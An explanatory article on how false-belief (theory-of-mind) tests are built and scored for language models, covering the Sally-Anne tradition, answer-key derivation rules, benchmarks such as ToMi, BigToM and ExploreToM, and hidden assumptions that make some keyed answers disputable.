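# False-belief scenarios in AI evaluation: fixing the correct answer and keeping the wording from giving it away

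## What a false-belief test asks, and what it takes to pass one

A false-belief test is a short story followed by a question. In the story, someone moves an object while one character is away, and the test-taker has to say where that character thinks the object is, or where she will look for it. Psychologists devised the test in the early 1980s to find out when children grasp that people act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. The wider ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from it, is called theory of mind.

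AI researchers have since tested language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, with the same kind of story. A pass is evidence about a model only if the correct answer is beyond dispute and the model could reach it only by tracking the character's belief. Both requirements date from the experiments with children.

### Maxi's chocolate and Sally's marble

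Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the founding experiment in 1983. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn retell its story in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Where will Maxi look for the chocolate when he comes home? He will look in the blue cupboard, because he last saw it there and has heard nothing since.

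Children aged three to nine watched two sketches that followed this pattern, and a child passed only by pointing to the original place in both. None of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. When four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetfulness does not explain most of their failures.

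Wimmer and Perner then continued the sketches so that the character wanted either to help a friend find the object or to keep a rival from it. Children who had correctly said where he would search also worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one. He means to lie to the rival, but because his belief is false, he sends the rival to the object. A child can predict this only by starting from what the character believes and then applying what he intends.

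Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used two dolls to act out a similar story in a study of autism. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Of 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 said she would look in the basket, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Most later work, with people and with machines, is based on this Sally-Anne version.

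The test uses a false belief because a true one would not show whether a child had considered what Sally believes. If Sally had stayed and watched Anne move the marble, a child who worked out Sally's belief would say "box", and so would a child who ignored Sally and reported where the marble is. When Sally is out of the room during the move, the two children give different answers, and the second child's is wrong.

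*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) describes two control questions that experimenters add to the belief question. The reality question is where the marble is now, and the memory question is where it was at the beginning. A child who answers "basket" to all three may not have noticed the move, in which case her answer to the belief question doesn't show that she understands what Sally believes.

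### Two plots, and beliefs about beliefs

The Maxi and Sally stories share the unexpected transfer plot, in which someone moves an object while a character is away. The other standard plot is unexpected contents, in which a container holds something other than its label or appearance suggests. Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced it in 1987 with a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, that held pencils. Kosinski (2023) wrote versions for language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. In one of them, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and does not look inside. She reads the label, so she should believe that she has found chocolate.

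The false belief arises differently in the two plots. Sally's belief about her marble was true at first but went out of date, whereas Sam's belief about the bag was false from the start because it came from a misleading sign.

Both stories concern a first-order belief, one character's belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief, and Perner and Wimmer tested it in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. Mary and John see the van in the park, and the driver says he will stay there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The driver then changes his mind and tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. The child is asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park. The van is at the church and Mary knows it, so a child who reports where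 the van is, or where Mary believes it is, will wrongly say the church. Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could answer correctly. Each further mind adds one to the order, so what Anne thinks that John thinks that Mary thinks is a third-order belief.

### Two conditions for a valid test

Not every test that involves other people's minds requires anyone to think about them. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, went through the classic measures and concluded that most do not require the subject to represent another's mental state. They also proposed two conditions for a valid task, which de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, carry over to language models:

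- **Non-merging:** the mental state that the subject attributes must differ from the subject's own.
- **Mentalizing:** no process easier than theory of mind may account for success.

In that review, Quesque and Rossetti judged false-belief tests an adequate measure, according to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, a 2026 paper on theory of mind in anxious people.

The plot guarantees non-merging, because the child knows that the marble is in the box while Sally thinks it is in the basket. (For a language model, "its own state" can only sensibly mean the facts as the story gives them.) Mentalizing is much harder to guarantee, because the test would have to rule out every easier way to arrive at the word "basket", and nobody can list all of those in advance.

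Even the Maxi story may have a shortcut. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes experiments in which the psychologist William Fabricius and his team added a third box. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and a red box stays empty throughout. Young children now said blue half the time and red half the time, as they would if they reasoned only that Maxi did not see the move and will therefore go to the wrong place. With two boxes, the only wrong place is the blue box, which is also the correct answer. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, a monograph on the subject, names this kind of thinking after the child's focus on what Maxi could see. If this explanation holds, some of the younger children who pass a two-place test have no grasp of what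 Maxi believes.

A shortcut that one kind of subject can use to pass a test may not undermine the test for another. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and counts as recognising itself if it reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by lifting its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, nor would it make the test worthless for children. By the same reasoning, decades of sound results with children do not make the Sally and Anne test sound for a language model, which has read far more stories than any child and may have learned other ways of finishing them. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language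 models have a theory of mind?*, therefore want researchers to rule out simpler explanations, including associative learning, as those who study animal behaviour try to do.

### From dolls to text

A false-belief test for children can be acted out with dolls, but a test for a language model has to describe the scene in words. Nematzadeh and colleagues generated their stories from a small grammar of people, objects and actions, which produced bare sentences such as "Sally exited the kitchen." The stories covered true beliefs, false beliefs and second-order false beliefs, each with memory, reality, first-order and second-order questions. They trained several neural networks of the time on thousands of these examples, and none met their passing threshold of 95% accuracy across the whole suite.

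Large language models have already been trained on a great deal of text, so researchers usually test them on a story without special training. Kosinski had 40 tasks written, 20 for each plot. For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 unexpected-transfer stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. Later studies of open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, reused these passages. Each passage stops just before a place word, for instance at "Sean thinks the book is in the". The Start location is where Sean first put the book, and the End location is where Anna moved it.

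This format still includes memory and reality questions, and they can greatly affect the results. Trott and his co-authors also gave the passages to 1,156 people online, and dropped 513 for wrongly answering a question about where the object was at the start or the end. The remaining people were right 82.7% of the time. Without that filter, and counting only replies that named one of the two places, the figure was 73.1%, slightly below the language model in the same study. Trott and his co-authors think the filtered figure better estimates what attentive adults do, which seems right, but people outscore the model only when the filter is applied.

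Telling the scene in words also changes it. A child watching dolls picks out for herself what matters, whereas a reader assumes the narrator had a reason for every sentence. As Hu and colleagues point out, telling the audience that Sam cannot smell what is in the bag would add almost nothing to an acted scene. In print, the same statement draws the reader's attention to the label.

### Scoring the answer

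One way to test a model is to score the text it writes. Kosinski had models complete a sentence instead of answering an open question, because answers to an open question can take many forms ("Popcorn", "There is popcorn in the bag"). In the sentence, Sam phones a friend to say that she has found "a bag full of", and the first word that names the contents, "popcorn" or "chocolate", counts as the answer. A parallel sentence, in which Sam opens the bag and looks in, serves as the reality question. De Haan and colleagues tested models that reason at length before they reply, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. They also graded the explanation, giving 0 points for incorrect reasoning and 1 for reasoning that comes close to the right answer.

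The other way is to skip the writing and read off the model's probabilities. At every point in a text a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Trott and colleagues took the probabilities of the Start and End words at the point where the passage breaks off, and computed the log odds:

log odds = log p(Start) − log p(End)

Say a model gives "box", the Start location, a probability of 0.6 and "basket", the End location, 0.2. The log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive number means that the model favours Start, which is correct when the character missed the move, and a negative number means that it favours End, which is correct when the character saw it. The score depends only on the ratio, so probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 give the same result, although that model would almost certainly have written some other word.

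The two methods can agree closely. The model in the 2022 study, OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), scored 74.5% by log odds and 73.4% when it produced the word itself. Log odds can also show a preference too weak to change the answer. For example, a model with log odds of +3 on every false-belief passage and +1 on every passage where the character saw the move would pick Start every time. It would get half the answers right, the same as chance, even though its log odds vary with what the character saw. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both measures for 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. The log odds of 14 models shifted reliably in the right direction with what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%. These models are fairly small,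 so the figures are no guide to the leading systems of late 2026. Log odds also cover only the model's immediate next word, so they miss whatever a reasoning model would have worked out in writing before answering.

Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, either. Kosinski found that the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks, close to GPT-3's 74.5% on the 192 passages, but his tasks were much harder to pass by guessing. Each had eight versions of a story with two prompts per version, and the model had to get all 16 right. Someone guessing between two words would pass a task about once in 65,000 attempts, but would score about 50% on the 192 passages.

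### A pass without a belief

In a simple unexpected-transfer story, Ben puts the jam in the fridge and goes out. While he is away, Clara moves it to the cupboard. Ben comes back and wants some jam. A reader who ignores Ben and Clara and just names the first place mentioned would correctly answer that Ben will look in the fridge.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Ben look for the jam? (first order) | fridge | fridge |
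| Where does Clara think Ben will look? (second order) | fridge | fridge |
| Where was the jam at the beginning? (memory) | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the jam really? (reality) | cupboard | fridge |

The rule of naming the first place mentioned passes the belief question, and it would give the same answer if the story stopped after its first sentence. It also gets the second-order question right. It fails only the reality question, which can be fixed by having it name the last place instead when the question contains the word "really". The rule then passes the controls that screen out an inattentive child. A true-belief control, in which Ben stays and watches, does expose the rule, because the correct answer becomes "cupboard" and the rule still gives "fridge".

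This can happen even in a carefully written story. A story that describes a transfer in the order it happened names the Start location before the End location, and when the character misses the move, Start is the correct answer. Order of mention does have some effect on language models. In the 2022 study, GPT-3 favoured the Start word more when the passage had named that place first, by 1.32 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn even odds into nearly four to one. Trott and his co-authors had varied the order of mention independently of what the character saw, and what the character saw still made a difference. If every passage had been a false-belief story that named the Start location first, the scores would not have shown whether a preference for Start came from the order of mention or from what the character had missed.

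## How the correct answer is derived from who saw what

Nearly every answer key for a false-belief scenario assumes that a character updates her belief to match an event if she perceives it or hears about it later, and otherwise keeps the belief she had. Ben was out when Clara moved the jam, so he still believes it is in the fridge.

This assumption is simple enough for a computer program to apply, and many designers of large tests now use programs to produce the correct answers. This makes the answer keys more reliable, but if a short program can work out every answer, it is less clear what a language model has shown by getting them right.

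### The update rule

Think of a story as a numbered series of events concerning one object. Let world(t) be where the object really is after event t, and belief(A, t) where character A thinks it is. Each relevant event also carries a place, v(t): the place to which someone moves the object, where someone sees it, or which someone names in talking about it. Then:

belief(A, t) = v(t), if A perceives event t

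belief(A, t) = belief(A, t − 1), if A does not

Hearing someone speak counts as perceiving, so the first line also covers a character who hears about a move later. The value of world(t) changes whenever anyone moves the object, no matter who is watching. A character has a false belief whenever belief(A, t) and world(t) differ.

A second-order belief needs a stricter condition. Let belief(A, B, t) be where A thinks that B thinks the object is:

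belief(A, B, t) = v(t), if A perceives event t and also perceives that B perceives it

belief(A, B, t) = belief(A, B, t − 1), otherwise

In the ice-cream van story, John and Mary each hear about the move while the other is absent. John doesn't know that Mary has heard, so he still thinks that she thinks the van is in the park.

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) implements a rule of this kind in code and illustrates it with the event "Beth left the kitchen". The program first lists the witnesses, who are all the people in the kitchen when Beth leaves. It then updates Beth's location in the world and in every witness's beliefs, while everyone else still believes she is in the kitchen. Nested beliefs also depend on who was in the room, because each witness assumes that the other witnesses know Beth has left and that nobody else does.

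Real situations are often less symmetrical, so Sclar and colleagues added two modifiers. One adds a secret onlooker, and the other makes a witness miss the event without anyone noticing, for instance because he is looking at his phone. Suppose Beth salts an apple while Diane secretly watches. Diane knows that the apple is salted and that Beth knows this, but Beth doesn't know that Diane knows.

### One story, event by event

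The story below is Nematzadeh and colleagues' second-order false-belief story, with its opening sentences merged into one event. The last two columns give the nested beliefs.

| Event | Milk is in | Anne thinks | Sally thinks | Anne thinks Sally thinks | Sally thinks Anne thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anne and Sally see the milk in the fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
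| 2. Sally leaves the kitchen | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| 3. Anne moves the milk to the pantry | pantry | pantry | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| 4. Anne leaves the kitchen | pantry | pantry | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| 5. Sally comes back and sees the milk | pantry | pantry | pantry | fridge | fridge |

If the story stops after event 3, it is an ordinary false-belief scenario in which Sally will look in the fridge and Anne expects her to. After event 5, Sally's belief is true again, but Anne did not see her come back and still expects her to look in the fridge. In the true-belief control, Sally never leaves, and every entry for event 3 becomes "pantry". These answers match the answer key that Nematzadeh and colleagues published.

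Event 5 requires the further assumption that anyone who enters a room sees at once what its containers hold. Nematzadeh and colleagues adopted it to avoid adding a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry" to only some stories, because a model could have learned to link that sentence with a particular answer.

The bottom-right entry looks wrong. Sally left Anne alone with the milk and came back to find it somewhere else, so she would surely guess that Anne had moved it and knows where it is. The rule can't produce this answer because it updates beliefs only from what characters perceive, not from what they infer. The published test avoids the problem by including only questions about what Anne thinks about Sally. In general, the rule gives a reliable answer key only when the characters have no clues from which to work out what they missed.

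A reader can also find any entry by going backward to the last event that meets the condition. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure how much nesting a question really requires. It splits the chain of beliefs into its successive parts and finds the event that settles each one. If the question is what Anne thinks Sally thinks after event 5, event 3 settles what Anne thinks and event 1 settles what she thinks Sally thinks, so the question depends on two events. If the question is what Sally thinks Anne thinks after event 3, event 1 settles both parts, so a reader who has worked out only Sally's own belief already has the answer.

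Many published second-order questions are of this easier kind. A study by You et al. found that two distinct events determine the answer to only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi, a widely used set of generated stories, and 6.6% of those in Sclar and colleagues' ExploreToM. The answer key can still be correct for the remaining questions, but answering one of them correctly is weak evidence of second-order reasoning.

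### Simulators that print stories

The oldest way to generate stories with a computed answer key is to have a program draw people, rooms, objects and containers from lists and insert them into stock sentences. The program also logs who was where, so it can apply the update rule and print the answers with the story. ToMi comes from such a program and has 5,994 questions, according to *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). Its characters can only enter a room, leave it, or move an object to another container. StorySim, the simulator in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), gives more control to the researcher, who maps connected places and sets the times of the key events. The program then writes a story that fits them.

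The correct answer is harder to derive when characters talk to each other, because a listener may or may not believe what she hears. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses stories with five characters and questions up to the fourth order, in which what the characters tell each other is meant to deceive. It assumes that a listener trusts a speaker who left the room after she did, since he may have seen something she missed.

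In one story by He and colleagues, Emma puts a pear in a blue suitcase and leaves, and Charlotte and Benjamin follow her out. Aiden then moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it to a red treasure chest and is the last to go. Aiden then tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe him because he left after they did. Isabella does not, because she left after him. Aiden still thinks the pear is in the crate. Few readers would reach exactly these answers on their own, so the researchers attach a list of their assumptions to every story.

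Simulated stories can also be odd, because ToMi picks objects and containers independently and may put an apple in a bottle. And they seldom contain a false belief unless the designer forces one in. Sclar and colleagues generated random stories from ToMi's three actions, with two to four people and two to four moves. Depending on the setting, only 5% to 9% of the questions had an answer that differed from the true state of the world. A model could have answered the rest correctly by reporting the facts.

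### BigToM's causal templates

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to generate more natural stories without giving up control over them. The method starts with a causal template, a set of slots linked by cause and effect. A character's perceptions lead to her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together lead to her actions. GPT-4 then fills each slot with one sentence.

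In one example, Noor, a barista, wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version of the next sentence Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. The rest of the story is the same, so the correct answer to what Noor believes is in the pitcher depends only on whether she saw the swap, and is "almond" if she did and "oat" if she didn't. Gandhi and colleagues credit a model with a false-belief answer only if it also answers the true-belief version correctly. They made 200 templates and combined the sentences of each in 25 ways, for 5,000 items.

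The template supports three main kinds of question. "Forward belief" asks what Noor believes, given what she saw. "Forward action" asks what she will do. "Backward belief" gives her action and asks what she must have believed. GPT-4, in its March 2023 version and with no worked example, got both versions right 97% of the time for forward belief, 79% for forward action and 40% for backward belief. (In these runs the story did not state Noor's initial belief.)

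The low backward score is partly a problem with the question. The update rule derives belief from perception, but a backward question starts from an action, which may fit more than one belief. If Noor makes the drink with the milk in the pitcher, she probably missed the swap, but she might have seen it and decided that almond milk would do. People chose the answer marked correct in only 72% of the backward false-belief cases. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change. If the correct answer must be beyond dispute, backward questions are much weaker evidence than forward ones.

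BigToM's answer key also depends on the quality of GPT-4's output, because no program tracks the events in the stories to check it. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 templates. One judged that 92% followed the intended structure, and the other judged that 96% did. About 3% of the generated stories contained commonsense errors, and later checks also found mistakes in the answer key.

### ExploreToM's search for hard stories

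Sclar and colleagues also computed the answer key, but they used a search algorithm to choose the stories. Their generator has a formal language of actions in which characters can enter and leave rooms, move an object to another container or room, change its condition, pass on news, and chat about a topic, privately or in front of everyone present. Each action has preconditions (Charles cannot enter the kitchen if he is already in it) and programmed effects on the world, each character's beliefs, and the characters' beliefs about one another.

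Someone has to write these effects by hand, but many actions can share them. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change something visible, so they have the same effect on who believes what. Poisoning the apple changes something invisible, so it affects beliefs in the same way as moving the apple from a drawer to the fridge. People who missed either event have no reason to suspect that anything has changed. A language model suggests specific actions of each type, but the program still computes the answers.

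The search uses A\*, a standard algorithm for finding a good path through a very large number of options. It builds a story three actions at a time and tests the model with questions about each partial story. It prioritizes extending the stories on which the model does badly, provided they seem likely to meet the researcher's requirements, such as three people and two rooms.

With some sets of actions, the search found stories on which GPT-4o answered only 9% of first-order questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered none correctly. The search kept stories that the models got wrong, so these figures do not measure their accuracy on typical stories. On a random sample of belief questions from stories selected against it, GPT-4o still answered 61% correctly. In a comparison using Llama 3.1 70B, the search produced stories only about two percentage points harder than those obtained by generating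 many at random and keeping the hardest.

The raw stories are lists of short, plain sentences. In a human check of 100 questions, the answers matched the answer key 99% of the time. Sclar and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the stories as natural prose, then filtered out rewrites that changed anyone's beliefs. On a new set of 100 questions about the rewritten stories, agreement fell to 89%. These stories were also easier for models, partly because the new wording sometimes made the characters' mental states more explicit. For these reasons, Sclar and colleagues use the plain versions for testing and the prose versions for training.

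### A gold belief after every sentence

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote the stories in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* by hand and recorded what the main character believes after each sentence. In the simplest type, Esther finds an opaque paper bag of sweets labelled "vegetables". Her recorded belief remains "unknown" while the narrator describes the contents and the label and mentions that she does not open the bag. It becomes "vegetables" only when she reads the label. If a model lists her belief as "sweets" after the sentence about the contents, it has given Esther a fact that only the reader knows. An answer key for the final question alone would miss this mistake if the model went on to answer "vegetables".

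Human authors can also include the kind of inference that the update rule leaves out. In another story, Esther shakes a gift box and can tell it holds small pieces, perhaps chocolate truffles or licorice. The card is from her parents, who are sure she will like the present. In the next sentence, the reader learns that she once told them truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. Her recorded belief then changes from "unknown" to "chocolate truffles", although the box contains licorice.

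Esther would have drawn this conclusion as soon as she read the card, since she already knew what she had told her parents. The record shows what a reader can establish about her belief so far, so it may lag behind what she believes.

Such cases call for judgement, and where a sentence allows more than one reading, Nickel and colleagues accept a set of beliefs instead of a single one. A model's chain of beliefs must match one of the valid chains and end in the right place, though it may skip repeated entries. The labour involved limits how far the method can scale. The collection has seven base scenarios, each with up to ten altered versions, and a template turns every task into 16 variants, for 1,088 questions in total.

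### PDDL-MIND: handing the tracking to a program

In all the computed answer keys above, a program creates the events and then follows their consequences. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to stories that other people had written. Its system, PDDL-MIND, is named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing what actions are possible and what each one changes.

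The system has a fixed set of seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. (The rule file printed with the paper has "hear" where the main text has "ask".) Each action has conditions and effects. For example, to grab an object, a person must be in the same place as it and not already holding it. Afterwards, she is holding it and has seen it.

A language model first translates the opening scene into this formal language, and then the story into a list of actions. The program runs through the list and skips any action whose conditions do not hold. After each step it records where the character is, which objects she has seen and which remarks she has heard. Finally, the language model reads this record and answers the question.

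Yi and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA has long sequences of one person's actions around the home, with questions about her beliefs and goals. In MuMa-ToM, several people act and talk. FANToM contains conversations where some people miss part of what the others say. In the comparison without verified states, GPT-4o received the translated actions but had to work out their consequences itself.

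| Benchmark | GPT-4o without verified states | GPT-4o with verified states | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| FANToM | 74.7% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

Verified states helped on all three benchmarks, but translating the story into a list of actions helped more on MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. GPT-4o scored only 61.4% on MMToM-QA and 41.8% on MuMa-ToM when it reasoned step by step from the original text. The list of actions raised those scores by 16 and 38 percentage points, compared with gains of about 11 and 9 from the verified states.

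Yi and colleagues then inspected 40 of the questions that the full system got wrong, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. In 13 cases the record of events was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27 the record was correct and GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one of these, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and shuts the door, and GPT-4o decided she had been looking for chips. The full system got about 12% of all questions wrong, and Yi and colleagues estimate that with perfect parsing and tracking it would still get roughly 8% wrong.

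They conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly by misreading events and losing track of them, and less by failing to reason about beliefs. They suggest that benchmark designers run the same check. If a model nearly solves the test once a program has supplied the states, the test was mostly measuring parsing and state tracking. Questions that remain hard are better candidates for testing belief reasoning.

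They also acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from how well their rules fit these benchmarks, in which case it would be little evidence about theory of mind in general. The scores by question type suggest another limit. On MMToM-QA, the full system raised GPT-4o's score on goal questions from 43.5% to 85.7%, but on belief questions only from 85.3% to 91.0%. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore had little to do with false beliefs. On MuMa-ToM, the score on belief questions rose much more, from 57.8% to 88.7%.

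### Whether tracking who knows what is part of belief reasoning

The main reply to Yi and colleagues is that keeping track of who knows what is part of reasoning about beliefs. PDDL-MIND's verified record includes what each character has seen and heard, as well as the state of the world. Under the update rule, what a character has seen and heard is nearly the whole answer to a false-belief question. If the record shows that Sally last saw the milk in the fridge, the model only has to repeat that location. A better test of Yi and colleagues' conclusion would give the model a verified account of where every person and object was, and leave it to work out who had noticed what.

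Some evidence suggests that this step is hard in itself. In *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), models listed the facts in 895 short stories and each character's beliefs. They recovered the narrated facts more reliably than the beliefs. In a second task, ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given beliefs to label on seven dimensions. They were right 72% to 97% of the time about how many minds a belief involved, but only 56% to 75% of the time about whether the information was private, shared or public. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing something that had happened in his absence. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about how to apply a label.

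You and colleagues provide evidence from newer models. They wrote stories in which a different event settles each part of a nested belief, so that a reader cannot stop early. GPT-6 Sol, answering directly, got 92.0% of the first-order questions right but only 32.5% of the fourth-order ones. (People found these hard too. In a small pilot in which they could not reread the story, they managed 6.7% at fourth order.)

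You and colleagues then had the model write down, for each event, who perceived it and who knew that the others had, and gave these notes to a small program that applied the rule. Across all orders, on the written narratives, GPT-6 Sol scored 58.0% when it reasoned step by step and 78.4% with the program. The improvement supports Yi and colleagues, since following the rule through several layers was clearly part of the difficulty. About a fifth of the answers were still wrong. The program makes no mistakes when the notes are right, so most of these errors must come from the model recording incorrectly who had perceived what.

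On the other side, Sclar and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse on questions to which every character would give the same answer than on questions whose answer depends on which character is asked about. It scored 37% on the first kind, which need no sense of who knows what, and 58% on the second. The search had picked stories that GPT-4o got wrong, which may have exaggerated the gap. Still, a low score on a complicated story is poor evidence that a model fails to understand beliefs unless the model can also follow the plain facts. Sclar and colleagues treat state tracking as a foundation for theory of mind, which seems more accurate than treating the two as rivals.

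A test can still be valid if a small program can compute its answer key. A pocket calculator can answer every question in an arithmetic exam, and the exam still tests arithmetic. It matters how the model reaches its answers. A model is doing what the test is supposed to measure if it keeps a record of what each character perceived and works out the beliefs from that, however mechanical the steps, but not if it merely names the first place mentioned.

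## Hidden assumptions and errors in the answer key

The update rule gives the right answer about Ben and his jam only if Ben remembers where he put the jam and has no reason to think that Clara has moved it. If Clara puts the jam in the cupboard every evening and Ben knows this, he will look there first. The story contains nothing on either point, so readers assume both conditions hold, usually without noticing. The answer key is beyond dispute only if all careful readers make the same assumptions.

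### Six premises behind one answer

In a short unexpected-contents story, a tin labelled "biscuits" is full of buttons. Priya finds the tin. What does she think is in it?

The expected answer, "biscuits", depends on at least six premises that the story leaves out, and denying any one of them changes the answer.

| Premise | A sentence that denies it | What Priya thinks is in the tin |
|---|---|---|
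| She looked at the label | The label faces the wall. | unknown |
| She understood it | The label is in Finnish, which she cannot read. | unknown |
| She remembers it | She found the tin a year ago and has forgotten the label. | unknown |
| She trusts it | She knows that her brother swaps labels as a joke. | unknown, but probably not biscuits |
| She has no better evidence | She filled the tin with buttons herself. | buttons |
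| She does not expect other contents | She knows that her mother keeps sewing things in old biscuit tins. | sewing things |

The last row is plausible. Many families keep sewing things in old biscuit tins, and a reader from one of them might give that answer to the original story. She would be marked wrong even though she had thought about Priya's likely belief at least as carefully as a reader who copied the label.

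An unexpected-transfer story assumes that the character does not expect the object to move or change while he is away. Nickel and colleagues wrote altered stories that deny several premises of this kind. Some characters cannot read the label, some filled the box themselves, and some hear about the contents from a known liar. In one story, Charlie buys green mangos, which then ripen and turn red, and the narrator says that Charlie does not know mangos do this. Without that statement, most readers would assume that he expects ripe fruit. His belief would then have changed although he saw nothing happen, which the update rule does not allow.

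### Stating the premises without giving away the answer

A fuller version of Priya's story could settle most of these points. In a shop, Priya picks up a sealed metal tin that she has never seen before. She reads the label, "biscuits", which is in her own language. A machine at the factory filled the tin with buttons by mistake. What does Priya think is in the tin?

Priya cannot see through the metal or the seal, and because the tin is new to her, she cannot have filled it. The shop setting gives her reason to believe the label, since people generally trust labels there and nobody expects to find a sewing kit in a sealed tin. No sentence mentions what Priya believes or doesn't know. However, the story is more artificial than the first version, and the extra detail about the label draws attention to the right answer.

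A shorter repair is to add "Priya does not know that the tin holds buttons" to the original, but this gives away much more of the answer. The story mentions only two possible contents, so a reader who rules out buttons is left with biscuits. Similarly, if the story says "Ben does not know that Clara moved the jam", the reader no longer has to work out what Ben missed by being away, which is the step the test is supposed to measure. The added sentence about Priya also doesn't guarantee that "biscuits" is correct, because she could be unaware of the buttons and still distrust the label.

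A scenario is safer if it states what the character could see, hear and do, and leaves the reader to infer what she concluded. Nickel and colleagues' basic story about Esther's paper bag mostly does this, although the reader still has to assume that Esther trusts the label.

### ToMi's missing pantry

Unstated assumptions have caused problems in published tests. The program that generates ToMi's stories picks objects, containers and rooms at random, which is harmless only if the choice cannot affect the answer. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) checked this with one story template in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. In the template, Oliver and Ethan enter the front yard, and Liam enters the kitchen. An object is in the basket. Ethan leaves the yard and enters the kitchen, and then Oliver moves the object to another container. The question is where Ethan thinks the object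 is.

ToMi's answer is always the basket. 80% of people agreed when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to the pantry. The study had 20 participants, so the percentages are rough. The likely reason for the gap is that pantries are usually in or near kitchens, and Ethan is in the kitchen, so he would see the apple arrive. The story never gives the pantry's location. To reach ToMi's answer, a reader has to infer that everything Oliver touches is in the front yard and know that ToMi's characters never change rooms unless a sentence reports it.

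The researchers repaired the stories by adding a sentence such as "The basket is in the front yard" after each mention of where the object is or where someone moves it. They also corrected some second-order questions that earlier papers had found were mislabeled, but they do not say how many. *Think Twice* (2023) used a version of ToMi with both kinds of correction. Two papers that report a "ToMi score" may therefore have used different stories and answer keys.

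Programs that track who saw what can also make mistakes. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) used Sclar and Kumar's tracking program to list the witnesses to each event in 600 ToMi story-question pairs. The researchers checked 50 of its outputs by hand, found two types of error, and corrected both throughout the collection. A faulty rule repeats its mistake in every story that fits the same pattern, so it can affect many stories, but a small manual check has a good chance of finding it.

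### Which BigToM questions people agree on

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) wanted to test a new reasoning method on BigToM but found incoherent stories and wrong answers in it. They had 510 people answer 600 of its questions online, 100 from each of six types, and kept only the 249 questions with more than 90% agreement.

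| Question | Average agreement, false belief | Average agreement, true belief |
|---|---|---|
| What does she believe, given what she saw? | 94% | 78% |
| What will she do? | 69% | 90% |
| What did she believe, given what she did? | 79% | 68% |

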